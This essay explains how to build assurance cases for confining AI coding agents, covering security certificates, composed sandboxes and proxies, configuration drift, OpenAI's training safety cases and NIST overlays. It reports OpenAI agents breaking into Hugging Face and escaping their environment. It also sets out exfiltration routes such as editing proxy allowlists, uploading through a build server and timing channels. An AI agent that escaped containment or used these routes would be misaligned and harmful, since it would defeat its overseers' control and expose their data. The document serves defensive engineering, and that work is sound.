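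Suppose a team claims that its coding agent can't read the developer's private keys, and reports as evidence that a test program inside the sandbox tried to open the key file and failed. One failed attempt proves little, so the team needs an argument that connects it to the claim. The argument is strong if the sandbox is a virtual machine and nobody copied the key file into it, because no command inside can open a file that isn't there. It is weak if the sandbox blocks the file by name, because the agent might reach the same file under another name.

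A reused component comes with evidence, such as published reviews, a history of attacks or, in seL4's case, a proof. The reviewer still has to establish that this evidence applies to the new system by checking whether the version, configuration, features, environment and adversary are the same as before.

### What a certificate covers

Some components come with a certificate from an independent evaluation. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data, sign it and handle keys. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and the US standards agency NIST and its Canadian partner issue the certificate. The certificate lists the exact version, the operating systems and processors tested, and a security level from 1 to 4. A public document called the security policy explains how to set up the module and which algorithms are approved.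 If a builder changes the code, moves it to an untested operating system or uses an unapproved algorithm, the test results no longer cover that use.

The certificate also covers only what is inside the module. OpenSSL had a validated module when Heartbleed became public in 2014, but the bug, a missing length check, was outside it, in the code that handles TLS messages. A server could follow the module's security policy exactly and still leak its private keys.

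Validation can miss faults inside the module too. In December 2013, OpenSSL's developers disclosed that one of the module's random-number generators failed whenever a program tried to use it. The module had passed validation, and users hadn't complained, presumably because nobody used that generator.

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating security products, including operating systems and firewalls. The developer writes a security target, which states the product's version and configuration, the threats it should resist and the assumptions about its operating environment. Evaluators check the product against that document. An assurance level from 1 to 7 shows how thoroughly they checked, so a product at level 4 may resist fewer threats than one at level 2.

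The assumptions behind a certificate can make it nearly worthless for confining an agent. Windows 2000 received level 4 in 2002 against requirements meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". Those requirements don't cover a coding agent that can act like a hostile user after reading a malicious file.

### Why two certified parts don't make a certified whole

A certificate supports a conditional statement: if certain assumptions hold, the component provides a certain guarantee. With A for assumptions and G for guarantees, two certified components give a reviewer

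A₁ ⇒ G₁ and A₂ ⇒ G₂

To conclude that the whole system has some property G, the reviewer must also show that A₁ and A₂ are true in this installation, and that

(G₁ and G₂) ⇒ G

The evaluators of each component couldn't have checked either step, because they didn't know what else the builder would install.

Suppose one certificate covers a sandbox whose programs can connect only to a proxy, and another covers the proxy, which forwards requests only to addresses listed in a settings file. The proxy's evaluators assumed that untrusted programs couldn't edit that file. If the builder keeps the file in the project folder, where the sandbox lets the agent write, the agent can add any address to it even though both products work as certified.

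The certified configurations can also conflict. If an operating system's certificate requires administrators to stop ordinary programs from creating namespaces, and a sandbox needs those namespaces, the builder can't use both products as certified. The Common Criteria include procedures for evaluating combined products, but these involve further work on how the parts depend on each other.

### An assurance case for the coding agent

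The claim to support is that the coding agent cannot send repository contents to an unapproved destination. In this example, the whole agent runs in a Firecracker virtual machine and installs packages from a read-only disk. Its only connection is to a proxy that runs on another machine and adds the credentials. The approved destinations are the model service, under the company's own account, and the repository.

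A reviewer can divide the claim into six sub-claims, one for each way the contents might get out. They could leave from a program outside the virtual machine, by a route that avoids the proxy, or through a mistake in the proxy's rules. An approved service could pass them on. The agent could change the rules, or a person or program outside could send the contents on the agent's behalf.

| Sub-claim | Evidence from existing components | New evidence needed | What would defeat it |
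|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everything the agent runs stays in the virtual machine | Attacks on and reviews of Firecracker and KVM | A record of every process during a full task, including hooks and add-ons | An unknown flaw in KVM, or an add-on that runs on the laptop |
| 2. The proxy is the only way out | The record of Linux's network controls | The start-up settings, and attempts to connect by every protocol, including name lookups | A shared folder that the laptop copies to online storage |
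| 3. The proxy allows only approved accounts and operations | The records of the proxy and its TLS library, and any FIPS certificate | The rules themselves, and test requests that carry a stranger's key | A flaw in the proxy, or a rule that checks only the domain |
| 4. Approved services don't pass the contents on | The services' own audit reports | The repository's sharing settings, and the model service's terms | A public copy of the repository, or an automatic notice to another site |
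| 5. The agent can't change the boundary | The operating system's file permissions | A list of who can edit each setting, and attempts to edit them from inside | A token that also lets the agent edit the proxy's settings |
| 6. Nothing outside sends the contents for the agent | Very little | A test of everything that opens or runs the agent's work | A build server that runs proposed changes with internet access |

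The last sub-claim is easy to overlook. Many teams have a build server that automatically tests each proposed change before anyone reads it. If that server can reach the internet, the agent can propose a test that uploads the repository, and the server will run it even if the virtual machine and the proxy work correctly.

For the new evidence, the team could plant a unique marker in a copy of the repository and have a test program try to send the marker through every listed route to a server the team controls. If the marker arrives, the claim is false. If it doesn't, the team knows only that those attempts failed, so the reviewer also has to check that the list of routes is complete.

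Anthropic lists an agent's runtime, orchestration layer and proxy among the targets of conventional attacks. The first and third sub-claims therefore depend on quick repairs as well as a good record. Even if all six sub-claims are true, the overall claim covers only the routes that the reviewer considered. For example, an agent could still leak a few bits of data through the timing of its approved requests.

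Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* documents part of such an argument for a real project. It describes a layered configuration for coding agents that is meant to defend against three failures: a session may read a credentials file to save the user a step, obey a malicious instruction in an incoming security report, or inherit keys through environment variables. Apache Magpie tells users that the setup doesn't eliminate the risk to their credentials but confines it to the project's own files. The document is good evidence for a claim about keys elsewhere on the laptop, but it doesn't support the claim about repository contents, because the setup leaves those files exposed.

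Writing out the sub-claims also shows a reviewer where to spend time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reviewer is 99% confident in each of the first five and 70% confident in the sixth. If they are independent, the probability that all six are true is

0.99⁵ × 0.70 ≈ 0.67

Making the first five certain would raise the combined probability only to 70%, while raising the sixth to 90% would bring it to 86%. More testing of Firecracker would therefore help far less than disconnecting the build server.

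### Compared with a wholly new design

Suppose a team writes its own virtual-machine software and proxy, 60,000 lines in all. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 300 hours to read it once. Nobody would have attacked the new code yet, so the team would also have to pay people to try to break it. If the team reused existing components, the reviewer might have only 700 lines of settings and integration code to read, which would take three and a half hours.

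The real difference is smaller, because the reviewer must also check whether the old evidence applies. That check should take no more than a few days if the component has a clear list of assumptions and recent outside reviews. If it has neither, the reviewer may have to read much of its code after all. With the team's own design, the reviewer could at least ask the authors to explain their assumptions.

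If a new design is small, a reviewer can check all of it. Suppose the part of the proxy that checks accounts and operations is a separate 200-line program. The reviewer can read it in an hour and list its interfaces: the incoming request, the rules file and the log. The policy might fit in three sentences: requests to the model service must use the company's account, requests to the repository service must concern this one repository, and the program must refuse everything else. The reviewer can then compare each line with that policy. With a 200,000-line proxy, the reviewer can only sample the code and trust other people's work on the rest.

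Small size helps even more after a change. If the team changes ten of the 200 lines, the reviewer can reread the whole program in an hour and doesn't have to guess which other parts depend on those ten. With the large proxy, the reviewer would normally read only the changed lines and might miss an effect elsewhere.

But a short program doesn't help with the fourth and sixth sub-claims, which depend on services and machines that the team didn't create. A reviewer who has read every line of the checker may still know nothing about the build server.

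### Configuration drift

An approval applies to the system as it was on the day of the review. Apache Magpie mentions adding a permitted host and attaching a new hook as typical changes, and explains its layers partly so that users can make such changes without breaking existing protections. A risky change may look harmless. For example, a developer might permit a documentation site without knowing that it also accepts uploads.

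Small risks add up over a year. If each change has a 2% chance of making one of the six sub-claims false, and the team makes 50 changes, the chance that at least one change does so is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

To detect drift, the team can record a hash of the approved settings and have the start-up program block the agent if the current settings don't match it. Any change to the settings then requires a short review and another run of the tests. The hash won't reveal changes elsewhere, such as a new upload function at an approved service or a newly public copy of the repository, so the team should also repeat the marker test on a schedule, perhaps every night.

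### OpenAI's safety cases for training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It left out companies that build products on top of those models, so it didn't address most builders of coding agents.

On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed safety cases for its own training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The proposal gives initial guidelines, and OpenAI was still writing the framework that would turn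 them into rules.

OpenAI's guidelines cover how developers train the model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment inside or outside the company. For containment, OpenAI recommends having partly trained models attack the sandboxes, the infrastructure around them and every service a model could access, such as an internet cache. Before July, those services would have included the package server. The guidelines also call for write-once storage of agents' records.

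*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a report on a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's review process for training runs. Someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors must get enough access to verify the case. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing all affected runs. This last rule addresses drift directly by withdrawing an approval when the evidence behind it no longer holds.

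OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Reuse helps less here than it does for an ordinary sandbox, because evidence about one model's behaviour may not apply to the next, and a more capable model is also a stronger adversary for the same sandbox. The evidence about containment therefore needs renewing even if the sandbox has not changed.

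OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company had introduced safety cases as a process by 18 November. It also says the company had cut the training cluster off from the internet and no longer relied on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI set these rules for itself, so outsiders need some way to check them.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Transluce, will receive safety-case documents and examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. But thezvi objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors have far less access than employees and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. If that is right, the assessors can judge some of the evidence in a safety case but can't confirm that the approved controls were in place during a run. A wider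 standard may come later, since thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027.

### NIST's control overlays

US government bodies and their auditors already use SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. Each control is a safeguard that an organisation can adopt and an auditor can check, such as keeping an approved baseline configuration. An overlay selects and adapts these controls for one kind of system, so auditors can apply methods they already know.

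NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to do this for AI. NIST gave it that name on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". It proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems.

None of the five had been adopted as a requirement by that date. The project's page listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline was for predictive AI, not agents. NIST had hoped to publish a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. It said organisations could use as many or as few of the suggestions as they liked.

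The catalogue already contains a control that suits agents. AC-25 requires a reference monitor that meets almost exactly the three requirements Anderson set in 1972, including small size. But none of the catalogue's three standard security baselines includes AC-25, so an organisation that follows only those baselines doesn't have to apply it. An overlay for agents could add it, which would give auditors a reason to ask how large the monitor is.

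### Grading sandboxes

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026 and still awaiting community review, lets a reviewer compare isolation products. Its author, georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, divides protection into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score:

- 0: no protection.
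- 1: a restriction that the agent's process can ignore.
- 2: a restriction enforced by software.
- 3: a restriction enforced by the kernel, which the process can't undo.
- 4: the thing to protect isn't there for an attacker to reach.

Separate scores show how finely a user can adjust each layer.

According to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Claude Code scores 3 for files and network but only 1 for credentials, so it fails. The taxonomy suggests adding a tool called nono, which scores 3 for credentials, and taking the higher of the two scores at each layer, so the combination passes.

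Taking the higher score has the same weakness as adding up certificates. It is correct only if the stronger protection covers every process and the two products don't interfere. The command sandbox in Claude Code, for instance, is off by default and doesn't cover Claude Code's add-ons. The scores also wouldn't reveal a badly chosen rule, like the one in Claude Cowork's proxy, because they describe types of mechanism.

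The scores need checking because, as TechRadar notes, nearly all of them come from product documentation, although the project includes a program that tests a real sandbox. Its author also found no score for how quickly a warning reaches a person or for what happens after containment fails. When he tried to score the environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped, the public information he used didn't cover its file or resource limits. For now, the taxonomy works best as a list of questions for a supplier.

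### Complacent reviewers

Familiar components may make reviewers careless. A reviewer who sees Firecracker, OpenSSL and a FIPS certificate may approve a system without checking how the parts connect, though the same reviewer would have stayed alert when reading an unfamiliar design.

In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case had failed to deal with the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, and so had treated the safety case as paperwork. Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

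Teams could require a reviewer to name one way in which each component's new setting differs from its old one, and require someone else to argue that the system is unsafe, as in OpenAI's dissenting reports. This is better than choosing unfamiliar components. A reviewer facing 60,000 new lines of code will get tired, and even an alert reviewer can lack the expertise to spot a subtle mistake in cryptography or memory handling.

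A team can also measure how careful its reviewers are. Suppose it plants 20 mistakes in a test copy of the system, ten in new code and ten in the settings of well-known components, all about equally hard to spot. If reviewers find nine of the mistakes in the new code but only four in the settings, familiarity is probably making them careless. The team could then ask someone who has never used those components to review the settings.
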